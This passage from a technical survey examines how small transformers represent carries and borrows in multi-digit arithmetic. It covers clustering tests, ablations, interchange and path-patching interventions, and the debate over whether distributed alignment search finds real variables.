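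The dip test measures the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest distribution with a single hump. The researcher then checks whether chance could explain a difference that large. Applied to all the dots, the test can show that there is more than one hump but not how many. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) applies it to the dots in two clusters and in the region between them, to find out whether that region is a gap or a continuum. This works well for carries. The researcher tests the "no carry" and undecided questions together, then the undecided and "carry" questions together, and a gap in both tests indicates three groups.

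In the balanced version of the invented data, the density of dots halfway between 0 and 0.5 is less than a quarter of its value at either group's centre, and the test detects the gap easily. The graded head shows one hump, as expected. With 135 "no carry" questions and 30 undecided ones, however, the expected dip falls from about 0.05 to 0.01. Chance alone often produces a larger dip in a sample of this size, so the test would usually miss the third state. The test can also mislead when a graded head depends only on the digit pair. The dots then form 19 separate clumps, and the test correctly rejects a single hump, but this doesn't show that the head has discrete states.

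*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) runs the dip test on the distances between all pairs of points, so no axis has to be chosen. Clustered data give one hump for short distances within clusters and another for long distances between them. This can show whether there are clusters, but not always how many, because three groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle give two humps, just as two groups do. If the researcher instead uses the ST labels to choose an axis, the test needs to be run on questions that were not used to choose it.

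When the digit sums are known, the curve through nineteen sums is the most informative of these methods, and comparing 8 with 7 is a good check on it. The methods that count groups are more useful when nobody knows what variable the head might hold.

### Evidence for a graded carry

There is a serious case for a graded code in a large language model. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They recorded the residual stream in the final layer and plotted it with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances. The points formed ten regions, one for each digit the model could write, and each region contained three clusters.

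These three clusters match the values of the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2 when three numbers are added. They don't correspond to the three values of ST, and none of them means "undecided".

What interested Wen and colleagues was the arrangement of points within and between clusters. They define a "carry potential" for each position, which is the total of the lower columns measured in units of the current column:

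$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, $r_2$ that of the one after, and so on. If those columns sum to 14 and 11 and the rest to 0, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the true carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues labelled the points with their potentials and found that the potential increased smoothly along the path from one carry cluster to the next. Mistakes were most common where the potential was close to a whole number. The error rates were fitted well ($R^2$ = 0.80) by a model in which the network rounds down a noisy version of the potential, with a noise level of about 0.05. They conclude that the carry is continuous inside the network and becomes discrete only when the network selects an output digit, and they criticise earlier work for treating internal states as discrete.

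The smooth ordering is good evidence that the final layer contains more than a three-valued carry. The errors are harder to interpret because a potential is close to a whole number mainly when the next column leaves the carry undecided or nearly undecided, and a discrete-state model that used only the next column or two would also fail in those cases.

Sums of two numbers could distinguish the explanations. Suppose the next column sums to 8, the one after it to 18, and the rest to 0, so the potential is 0.98. This question is easy for a model that records ST, because the 8 rules out a carry. A noisy potential with an error of 0.05 would cross the threshold about a third of the time. If the next column instead sums to 10 and all the lower ones to 0, the potential is exactly 1. The noisy model would then be wrong half the time, while the question would still be easy for a model that records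 ST.

The small addition models almost certainly don't round a potential of this kind. To write the leading digit of a five-digit sum, they would have to distinguish 44444 + 55555, with a potential of 0.99999, from 44444 + 55556, with a potential of 1. A model that answers more than 99.999% of questions correctly, on tests with extra cascades, can't have noise anywhere near 0.05. It could still hold a separate graded sum for each column, since 8, 9 and 10 are much further apart relative to the full range. The curve through nineteen sums would show whether it does.

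### What the next component does with the groups

A plot of a head's output cannot establish how many states the rest of the model distinguishes. Suppose an MLP neuron reads the invented head and computes ReLU(*x* − 0.6). The group averages of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0, 0 and 0.4. If later components relied only on this neuron, the undecided state would effectively merge with the group averaging 0, though the plot of the head would still show three groups. An MLP can also create groups that the head's output lacks, as it does when it sharpens a graded sum.

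This is why P10.L0.H1 remains unresolved. Quirke and colleagues note that the MLP at the same position could turn the head's output into either two or three states, and that they couldn't tell which. Plotting the MLP's output would help, but the same question would then arise about whatever reads that output.

In the weekday study, the evidence for discrete states depended on the layer. Gupta and colleagues moved an internal vector of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle of days in equal steps and measured how much the model's output changed. In an early layer, the output changed little near each day and a lot between days, as if the model had seven states. In a late layer, the change was much smoother. They caution that researchers don't yet know whether a region of weak response reliably marks a state, and weekdays are a favourable case because they are already discrete. But the experiment measures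 the model's response, which is needed to distinguish a state from a cluster of points, and the same kind of intervention is possible on a carry head.

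## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the states

A model may never use the groups that appear in a head's plot. They may lie along directions that later weights ignore, or a later head may recompute the carry from the digits. To test this, a researcher changes the head's output partway through a run and checks whether the answer changes as the supposed state implies.

### Replacing an output with its average

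The simplest intervention is mean ablation:

1. Run the model on many questions, record the node's output for each, and average the vectors.
2. Run the model on a test question, and put the average in place of the node's output.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and record the answer.
4. Repeat with other test questions, and count how often each answer digit goes wrong.

When Quirke and colleagues ablated P10.L0.H1 in their five-digit model, the model got worse at predicting the top four answer digits but not the tens and units.

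When a head has only a few states, replacing its output with the average can have the same effect as setting it to one of those states. The invented head from the previous section writes 0 for no carry, 0.5 for undecided and 1 for carry. Its average over random questions is 0.5, so this ablation marks the column as undecided every time. If the rest of the model then applies TriAdd, the carry out of the tens will still be right in 55% of random questions. A two-state head that writes 0 or 1 has an average of 0.45. A later component with a threshold at 0.5 would treat that as "no carry", so only questions with a carry would go wrong.

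Resample ablation avoids in-between values by replacing the node's output with its real output on another random question. However, two random questions have the same two-valued carry about half the time, so a node that fully determines a digit would seem to matter in only about half the tests.

The choice of method can change the result considerably. The five-digit model kept 94% of its accuracy with 48 of its 152 nodes when the outputs of the other 104 were replaced with their averages. When they were replaced with the same nodes' outputs from other questions, accuracy fell to 62%. Keeping 48 random nodes gave 0% under both methods. The chosen nodes matter most, but wrong information from the others can still spoil an answer.

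Neither kind of ablation can count states. A node may be essential whether it holds two values, three or a full digit sum.

### Swapping outputs between two questions

An interchange intervention uses two questions, a donor and a recipient:

1. Run the model on the donor, and save the node's output.
2. Run the model on the recipient, and replace the same node's output with the saved vector.
3. Let all later components run on the changed vector.
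4. Compare the answer with a prediction made in advance.

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. To test several heads together, the researcher replaces all their outputs with those from the same donor.

The model writes its answer one digit at a time and takes each digit as input for the next, so an early change can affect later digits indirectly. Feeding in the recipient's original answer digits prevents this. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, such as one between 47 + 35 and 27 + 15, whose tens digits sum to 7 and 3, are also a useful check of interchangeability.

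### A swap that separates two states from three

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many states a head uses for the tens column. The recipient is 27 + 15 = 42. Its tens digits sum to 3, so their state is 0, and the units carry a 1 into the tens. The donor is 57 + 45, whose tens digits sum to 9, so their state is U.

With a three-state code, the swap makes the tens column undecided while a carry still arrives from the units. The tens column should then produce a carry, changing the hundreds digit from 0 to 1. The tens digit stays at 4 because the model calculates it separately, so the answer becomes 142. With a two-state code, the digit pairs 2 + 1 and 5 + 4 both mean "no carry", so the answer stays at 42.

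An answer of 142 doesn't establish a three-state code, because a head that holds the resolved carry, SV, would also produce it. The donor sum is 102, so its tens column ultimately produces a carry. A second recipient, 22 + 11 = 33, can distinguish a three-state code from a resolved carry. Its units produce no carry, so transplanting an undecided tens state should leave the answer at 33, while transplanting an SV of 1 should change it to 133.

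If the answer never changes, the researcher may have chosen a head that the model doesn't use. The researcher can check for this with a donor of 87 + 65. Its tens digits sum to 14, so it should change the hundreds digit under both the two-state and the three-state code.

| What the head holds | 57+45 into 27+15 | 57+45 into 22+11 | 87+65 into 27+15 | 87+65 into 22+11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC (two states) | 42 | 33 | 142 | 133 |
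| ST (three states) | 142 | 33 | 142 | 133 |
| SV (resolved carry) | 142 | 133 | 142 | 133 |
| SS, with SC in another head | 142 | 33 | 42 | 33 |
| "Sum is 9 or more", with SC in another head | 142 | 33 | 142 | 33 |

Each row has a different pattern, so the four swaps together identify the code. Only the last column distinguishes ST from "sum is 9 or more".

Another useful donor is 54 + 45 = 99. Its tens are also undecided, but its units produce no carry. If the head holds ST, this donor should have the same effect as 57 + 45.

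A graded digit sum would give the same answers as ST, so the researcher still needs to check the curve through all nineteen sums for gaps. The researcher should also repeat the swaps with many other digit pairs.

### What the published swaps found

The 2025 version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues lists what they expected each node to do and what they found when they swapped its output. These are the entries for the carry:

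| Head (with the MLP at its position) | Expected to hold | Found to depend on | Answer digits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P8.L0.H1 | ST of the hundreds | A carry in the hundreds | Top two |
| P9.L0.H1 | ST of the tens | A carry in the tens | Top three |
| P10.L0.H1 | Tens and units combined | A carry in the units | Top four |
| P11.L0.H1 | Thousands and all lower columns combined | A carry in the thousands | Leading digit |
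| P11.L0.H2 | ST of the ten-thousands | A carry in the ten-thousands | Leading digit |
| P14.L0.H1 | Tens, plus information from position 10 | The tens, and the earlier value if it differs | Hundreds |
| P15.L0.H1 | SC of the units | A carry in the units | Tens |

The results are good evidence of where the model handles each carry, but much weaker evidence of the number of states. Most of these heads are described as "triggering on" a carry value, which would be equally true of a head that held only SC. The table has no separate result for donors that sum to 9. The findings are consistent with the three-valued account, as Quirke and colleagues say, but also with a two-valued one. The findings for P10.L0.H1 and P11.L0.H1 mention only one column each, so they do not confirm that these heads combine columns.

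P14.L0.H1 acts just before the model writes the hundreds digit, which depends on the carry out of the tens. Quirke and colleagues found that this head calculates the carry again from the two tens digits, even though the model already has an accurate value for it from position 10. That earlier value matters only if it differs from the head's result, which can happen only when the tens digits sum to 9. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned the direct calculation early in training, because it gives the right carry 90% of the time, and later learned to use the value from position 10 for the rest.

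This is the strongest hint in the table that the model treats 9 as a separate state, but a two-state head could produce the same pattern if a later component adds a 1 whenever either P14.L0.H1 or the earlier value indicates a carry. The earlier value would then make a difference only when the tens sum to 9. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher could take a question whose tens sum to 3 and change only the earlier value, from "no carry" to "carry". The hundreds digit should increase by 1 if either signal is enough, and stay the same if the model uses the earlier value only for undecided columns.

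The example also shows how easily a researcher could test the wrong head. P9.L0.H1 is the obvious choice for the tens, but the hundreds digit gets its carry from P14.L0.H1, so swapping P9.L0.H1 in 27 + 15 should leave the answer at 42 even if the head holds all three states. A better recipient is 44427 + 55515 = 99942, where the three highest columns each sum to 9. Changing the tens state from 0 to U at P9.L0.H1 should send a carry through the top three answer digits but leave the hundreds digit at 9, giving 100942. This error would be hard to explain in any other way.

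### A binary carry and three groups

In the 2026 version, Quirke and colleagues looked more closely at two models that add six- and eight-digit numbers and two that add and subtract numbers of those lengths. Swaps that changed only the deciding carry flipped exactly the expected answer digit, while swaps between questions with the same carry did not. They concluded that each column's carry is a "binary make-carry", which corresponds to SC, and that the model resolves chains of carries later. Yet the same version reports that PCA always separates the three ST classes.

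Both findings could be true if later components apply a threshold that merges the 9s with the lower sums, as the MLP neuron in the previous section does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls part of a vector "behaviorally binary" if it affects later processing only through its sign. A model that used only the sign of a head's output would need another way to recognise a 9, such as using a second head or attending to the digits again.

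The choice of donors could also explain the difference. If the swaps compared only clear carries with clear non-carries, they could not have revealed a third value. Or two later components might use the same head's output differently, one separating 9 from 10 and the other 8 from 9. The apparent number of states would then depend on which answer digit the researcher measured. The published plots also come from a different model, a five-digit one that was not among the four.

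A threshold seems the most likely explanation because it fits the late resolution of carries. If the early heads don't pass on which columns sum to 9, the model has to compute this later. The four swaps described above would test this. If the threshold is between 9 and 10, the answers should match the SC row of the table, even though the plot shows three groups.

### Swaps that create unnatural states

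A swapped vector comes from a real input, but the swap may combine it with activations that never accompany it on an ordinary question. For example, when the vector from 57 + 45 is swapped into 27 + 15, one head indicates that the tens digits sum to 9, while the rest of the model still has access to the digits 2 and 1.

Swapping only part of a vector can be worse. The invented head described earlier outputs (−1, 0) for no carry, (0, 1) for undecided and (1, 0) for carry. Copying just the second coordinate from an undecided output into a carry output gives (1, 1), a point the head never produces. Grant and colleagues proved that, for almost any shape of data, coordinate swaps will eventually produce vectors outside the natural region. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural vectors in practice.

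This is harmless if later layers respond as they would to a natural vector, but Grant and colleagues constructed a small network where they don't. It has three units and gives answer A if any of them is active. Real A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no real input activates the third. The researchers took vectors from B inputs and added the average difference between A and B. This changed the answer to A, but for one of the two B inputs it did so only by activating the third unit, which is not how the network normally produces A. They also showed that such a swap can look harmless on some inputs and change the answer on others, so it is important to vary the digits in the other columns.

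A patched vector can look natural even when the intervention works through the wrong mechanism, so checking that it looks natural is not enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions depended on them. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce vectors closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

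They had more success with a test that limits each later MLP neuron to the range of values seen in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision remains. For the carry, a researcher could patch 27 + 15 to give 142, then limit the neurons to values from questions with a real carry into the hundreds. If the leading 1 disappeared, the patch probably relied on something abnormal. In the planted models, the test caught 80–94% of false successes when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

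### The dispute over swapping one direction

A head's output may contain other information besides the carry, so researchers often want to swap only the direction that seems to hold it. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{recipient}}\big)\, v$$

A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds *v* by training it to produce the intended answers.

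Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a successful direction can combine two parts that the model doesn't use: one that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but never varies. Their toy network turns an input *x* into the vector (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output normally depends only on the third number. If the recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5, swapping along an equal mix of the first two directions changes the recipient's vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, the same as if the third number had been swapped.

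They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream.

| What they swapped | Average loss of preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
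|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A loss above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream direction passed both checks. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concluded the method can create a variable where the model has none.

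Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that flipping 4.2% of answers is a failure to find anything, so it can't be a misleading success. In their own work, they often see accuracies around 85%. They also pointed out that a preference can fall by half without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with a 50% effect each would together change the answer.

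Wu and colleagues also rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural activity varies in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction will often include a part that later layers ignore and fail the test. Their example was the third number in the toy network. Swapping it changes the output from 1 to 5, but they calculated an output of only 1.8 when the ignored part is removed.

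That calculation depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors in their experiments. Wu and colleagues thought rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the rescaled swap gives 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the toy network has only one output, so the example can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's axes would make the misleading direction the genuine one.

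The evidence from GPT-2 doesn't depend on the toy network. Researchers have good reason to be suspicious when an effect appears if they swap one direction but vanishes if they swap the whole activation. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same accuracies, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret a partial effect.

Liu and Chen's experiments partly support both sides. When they trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the natural signal is stronger, the share in GPT-2 was at most 7%. In unmodified models, no more than 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed signs of an abnormal pathway. But when they barred DAS from the main directions that carry the information,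 about 30% of the remaining successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious, though Liu and Chen call these only candidates. Their test would also miss most pathways that use unusual combinations of normal values.

The risk is smaller for a carry head if the researcher swaps its whole output or uses directions from PCA. Any direction along which the output never varies is at right angles to every principal component with nonzero variance, so a component from the plot can't contain an exactly dormant part, although a direction trained with DAS can. Comparing the partial swap with a swap of the whole output is still a quick check.

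### When several heads carry the same state

Swapping a head's state can also have no effect even though the model uses that head. Suppose three heads each write −1 for no carry and 1 for carry, and a later component reads the sign of their total. On a question with no carry, the total is −3. Swapping one head's state raises the total to −1, which is still negative, so the output doesn't change. Swapping two raises it to 1 and produces a carry. A researcher who tested each head alone would wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them.

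Quirke and colleagues similarly found that, in the addition models, several heads deliver each resolved carry and no single node is necessary. Ablation can also hide a head's role because later components in language models sometimes compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one.

The order of names in GPT-2 is a clear example from a language model. Wu and colleagues used DAS on each head in the most important layer and got 0% interchange accuracy for every head. Using the two most important heads together gave less than 20%, and using the combined output of all the layer's heads gave about 48%. Measuring the change in the model's preference, as Makelov and colleagues did, can reveal contributions too small to flip an answer.

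Wu and colleagues looked for the relevant group of heads by starting with all of them and leaving out one at a time to see which omissions lowered the accuracy most. In a small addition model, a researcher can try every combination. Three heads at one position give only seven combinations, but heads at different positions can carry the same state, and five positions with three heads each give 32,767.

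## Following the carry from single heads to the answer

To produce a correct sum, the model needs heads that record carries, but it also has to combine the columns, move the result to the position where it writes each digit, and add it to the digit sum there. The 2026 version of the addition study follows the carry through these steps in a family of models.

### Forty-six models

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small models, of which 16 add, 7 subtract and 23 do both. Twenty-nine of them (13 adders, 2 subtractors and 14 mixed models) make fewer than ten mistakes per million questions on each operation they perform. The paper gives the cut-off as 99.99% accuracy, but the error counts it lists match the total of 29 only if the cut-off is 99.999%. The largest of the 29 adds 13-digit numbers.

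An automated search found the same parts in all the accurate models, but in different places. In one six-digit adder, the nodes that record ST for the two highest columns come last, at the plus sign that this model writes before its answer. Some models split the digit sum SA between two heads, and some also compute SC, which they don't need if they have ST. The models are public, and the page for *QuantaMaths*, a six-digit mixed model, lists a file of such findings, with entries like "node P12L0H1 implements the feature A3.ST".

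The search looks for parts the researchers defined in advance. It can show that a part is missing, but it is less able to show that the parts work together. To show that, Quirke and colleagues used swaps and other interventions in four models that add, or add and subtract, six- and eight-digit numbers. The claim that all 29 models use one algorithm therefore rests on close study of four and a coarser check of the rest.

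### Up to the leading digit

The five-digit adder still has the most detailed map. This table applies that map to the sum 27458 + 71549 = 99007, which contains all three ST values. The model writes the answer as 099007, so it has to compute the leading 0 before writing the other digits.

| Node | What it should compute | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| P8.L0.H1 and MLP | ST of the hundreds (4 + 5) | U |
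| P9.L0.H1 and MLP | ST of the tens (5 + 4) | U |
| P10.L0.H1 and MLP | Carry out of the tens, using the units (8 + 9) | 1 |
| P11.L0.H1 | Carry out of the thousands (7 + 1), using all lower columns | 0 |
| P11.L0.H2 | ST of the ten-thousands (2 + 7) | U |
| P11.L0.MLP | Carry out of the ten-thousands | 0 |
| P11.L1.MLP | Leading digit | 0 |

The units produce a carry, which passes through the tens and hundreds and stops at the thousands, because 7 + 1 + 1 is 9. The ten-thousands column is undecided and receives no carry, so the leading digit is 0. At each position after that, two first-layer heads supply the column's digit sum, a third supplies the carry into it, and the MLPs combine them.

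However, the table can't show the whole route. P11.L0.H1 is in the first layer, so it can't read what the nodes at positions 8, 9 and 10 computed in that layer. Only a second-layer head can bring their results to position 11, and the table lists none. There must be at least one, because ablating P8.L0.H1 damages the leading digit. The swaps are also consistent with this, since they showed P11.L0.H1 responding to a carry in the thousands, and no effect from the lower columns was reported. The table is better understood as a list of what the model must have worked out by each position than as a map of how information moves between heads.

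The gap probably exists because Quirke and colleagues built the map by ablating one node at a time. If two or three second-layer heads bring the same carry to position 11, removing any one of them changes little. They found this kind of redundancy in later experiments.

### How the carry reaches the answer

Those experiments used path patching, which changes a head's output for only one chosen component, rather than for every later component as an ordinary swap does. Here, that component was the last-layer MLP, which Quirke and colleagues call the combiner, at the position where the model writes a digit.

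Quirke and colleagues used path patching to swap in the "deciding" carry. For any answer digit, the deciding column is the first column to its right whose digits don't sum to 9. For the leading digit of 27458 + 71549, this is the thousands column. Swaps that changed the deciding carry had the expected effect on the combiner, and control swaps with the same deciding carry did not. Several heads delivered the carry at once. Quirke and colleagues rate their confidence in the path patching as medium. They did not find a head that selects the deciding column, so they can't explain how the model chooses it.

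Kruthoff found a similar division of labour in models he trained separately, where second-layer attention determines which positions need a carried 1 and the final MLP adds it.

Redundancy increases with the number of digits. Removing all the nodes that perform one subtask does more damage than removing any one of them, and this gap widens from 5 to 13 digits. If the redundancy came from spare capacity in small models, the gap should shrink as the task gets harder.

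The carry also appears later than in the idealised algorithm, which resolves every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign. Linear probes found the resolved carry only where the model was about to use it for an answer digit, a lag of two tokens in the five- and six-digit models and three in the eight-digit model. This makes sense for a model that writes one digit at a time, since it doesn't need the carry into the tens until it writes the tens digit. But a linear probe can only find what a weighted sum can recover, so the model may hold the carry earlier in another form.

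The probes work less well in adders for 10 to 13 digits. The outputs for carry and no carry lie closer together along the carry direction, and Quirke and colleagues could no longer determine where the running carry comes from. They suggest that the model uses a place-value code, in which each column contributes an amount that depends on its position. Fitting more columns into the same range would shrink the differences between the states.

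That suggestion is hard to fit into a purely discrete account, because a place-value code has the same general form as the carry potential that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B, which is a graded quantity. Still, the 13-digit adder made one mistake in a million questions, so weak separation doesn't mean that the model adds unreliably. The combiner has to turn the carry into a clear choice between two digits, whatever form the carry has when it leaves the heads.

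### What a step response shows

To see how the combiner does this, Quirke and colleagues moved its input gradually from one state to the other. If $x_A$ is the input on a question without a carry and $x_B$ the input on one with a carry, the researcher feeds in

$$x(\alpha) = x_A + \alpha\,(x_B - x_A)$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A combiner that treats the carry as a quantity should respond in proportion, so that a quarter of the change in the input produces about a quarter of the change in the output. A combiner that treats it as a state should hardly respond at first, then switch over a short stretch of $\alpha$, and hardly respond again after that. Quirke and colleagues found a step of this kind in adders of five sizes, from five to 13 digits, and in the mixed models.

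The researcher has to measure something that can change gradually, such as the difference between the model's scores for two digits, because the digit the model outputs always changes in one jump, however its internal state changes.

A step is informative because networks don't produce one automatically. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They mixed the internal vectors of two prompts after the first layer, in 50 increments, and measured how far the last layer's vector moved. When the prompts called for different continuations, such as "the street was very" and "the street was in", the curve was flat, then steep, then flat. With near-synonyms, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. Untrained models also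 gave nearly straight lines, and the steps became sharper with training. A step therefore reflects a learned tendency to ignore small differences within a region and respond strongly at its edge.

This is direct evidence that the components receiving the carry treat it as discrete. It complements the plots, which show only what the heads output. It doesn't show that the heads output discrete values, because a threshold applied to a graded input also produces a step. Every input between the two ends is also artificial, so the response to these inputs may not reflect how the model normally behaves.

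Nor can the step settle whether ST has two states or three. The combiner receives the resolved carry, which is always 0 or 1, so a single step is what both accounts predict. The same method could settle it if someone applied it earlier in the model. Suppose a researcher takes a head that supplies the ST of the tens, moves its output gradually between the averages for two states, and watches the score for the hundreds digit:

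| Change in the tens state | Three states, carry from units | Three states, no carry from units | Two states (SC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry to undecided | Step | Flat | Flat |
| Undecided to carry | Flat | Step | Step |

The step moves from one stretch to the other depending on the units if there are three states, but does not move if there are only two. This would be a good test of the finding that the early heads pass on only a binary carry. It also has an advantage over swaps, because a step in the wrong place would show where the threshold lies.

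### Keeping only the mapped nodes

In the sufficiency test, the five-digit adder kept 94% of its accuracy with only the 48 nodes on its map, while random sets of 48 gave 0%. This is better evidence that the map is complete than interventions on single parts, which can't show that nothing is missing.

The first number is impressive, but the second is less so because random sets fail so easily. If only five of the 152 nodes were indispensable, a random set of 48 would contain all five about once in 370 tries. Nearly every random set would then fail, even if the other 43 nodes on the map were a poor choice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit beats all 100, which illustrates how easy this test is to pass. A more demanding control would keep the nodes that single ablations show to be indispensable and choose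 the rest at random.

The drop to 62% when the missing nodes received outputs from other questions matches a result for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that using outputs from other inputs gave that circuit systematically lower scores than using averages, so this weakness is not specific to the addition map.

### The heads that single tests missed

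The sufficiency test was most useful in the six-digit mixed model, where the map failed it. The mapped nodes still produced the correct sign every time, for additions and for both kinds of subtraction, but they got certain digits of the subtractions wrong.

Quirke and colleagues traced the loss to attention heads in the last layer, at the positions where the model writes the failing digits. Single-node ablation had identified these heads as useful for other digits but not for the failing ones. Restoring roughly ten of them repaired the subtractions, while restoring the same number of random nodes did almost nothing. Restoring random nodes began to help only at about 80 nodes. This is a much better control than the one for addition, because it starts from a map that already works in part. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layer and positions.

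They then checked what the restored heads do:

1. The heads attend to the lower digits of the two numbers, where a borrow would start.
2. A decoder applied to what the group writes recovers the resolved borrow every time.
3. Swapping the whole group's output changes the answer digit every time, while control swaps with the same deciding borrow never do.
4. Swapping any one head has almost no effect.

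The heads carry the borrow as a group, so testing them one at a time was bound to miss it. Plotting only the heads on the original map would have left out the ones that matter most for these digits.

Single-head ablation can also miss backup heads in language models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. The backups do little while the main heads are intact, so ablating them one at a time barely distinguishes them from irrelevant heads. Ranking heads by single ablation scored 0.603, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

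Their remedy is to measure each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

where *S* is the set of main heads. This ranking scored 0.941. The method depends on choosing the right *S*. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, below guessing. In an addition model, a researcher could begin with any head known to deliver a carry, remove it, and see which others become important. The borrow heads may not be backups in the strict sense, since they could all be active at once, but either arrangement defeats a test of one head at a time.

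In the eight-digit mixed model, one head delivers the borrow instead of three, and it attends to the equals sign and the answer's sign, not to the digits. The model must therefore have gathered the borrow at those positions first. Quirke and colleagues describe this difference as redundancy becoming concentrated as models grow, but that conflicts with their own finding that redundancy in adders increases with the number of digits. With only one trained model of each size, the difference between six and eight digits could easily be an accident of training.

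Relays of this sort also appear in the multiplication model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, which predicts each answer digit at the space before it. For column 3, a middle column, swapping the vector at its own space changed the digit to match the donor's carry in 46% of cases after the third of six blocks and 84% after the fifth. For the next column up, swapping at its own space had no effect until the fifth block. Before that, the swap worked best at the space for the column above, succeeding in 36% to 39% of cases. That column's digit depends on the same carry, so the model seems to assemble the carry there and pass it on. The carry in this model takes values up to 30, and for column 3 a swap shifted the digit by the difference between the two carries in at least 95% of cases. However, the swapped questions had matching column sums, so the vector may hold the column's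 total including the carry rather than the carry alone.

### Heads that both add and subtract

Subtraction might have needed its own set of heads. Instead, most heads in the mixed models do several jobs. Quirke and colleagues started some of these models from the weights of a trained adder, then trained them on four subtractions for every addition. One of them uses 96 nodes, including 48 inherited from the adder:

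| Type of question | Nodes used (of 96) | Inherited nodes used (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 |

On average, an inherited node serves 2.3 of the three types and a new one about 1.5. A head that used to supply only the digit sum now typically supplies three results. For a column with 7 above 3, these are 0 for addition, 4 for subtraction with a positive answer and 6 for subtraction with a negative answer. Nodes that recorded the three-valued carry now also record the three-valued borrow. Mixed models that Quirke and colleagues trained from scratch also share heads, so inherited weights are not the cause of the sharing. Larger models trained on ordinary text may be organised differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that addition and subtraction in pretrained language models use largely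 distinct sets of MLP neurons, but it compared neurons, not heads.

If one head supplies material for three operations, the carry and the borrow could interfere with each other. To see how the six-digit model keeps them apart, Quirke and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the directions that represent them. The cosine is 1 if two directions lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The borrow directions for the two kinds of subtraction had a cosine of about 0.9 (about 26 degrees), while the addition carry had a cosine of only about 0.21 with them (about 78 degrees). Two random directions in a space of 500 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the overlap between the carry and the borrows is small but probably not zero.

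The two borrows arise from opposite comparisons of the digits, but both reduce the answer digit by 1. The direction therefore seems to represent what the combiner should do, not how the borrow came about. Although a carry has the opposite effect, the model does not represent it with the opposite direction.

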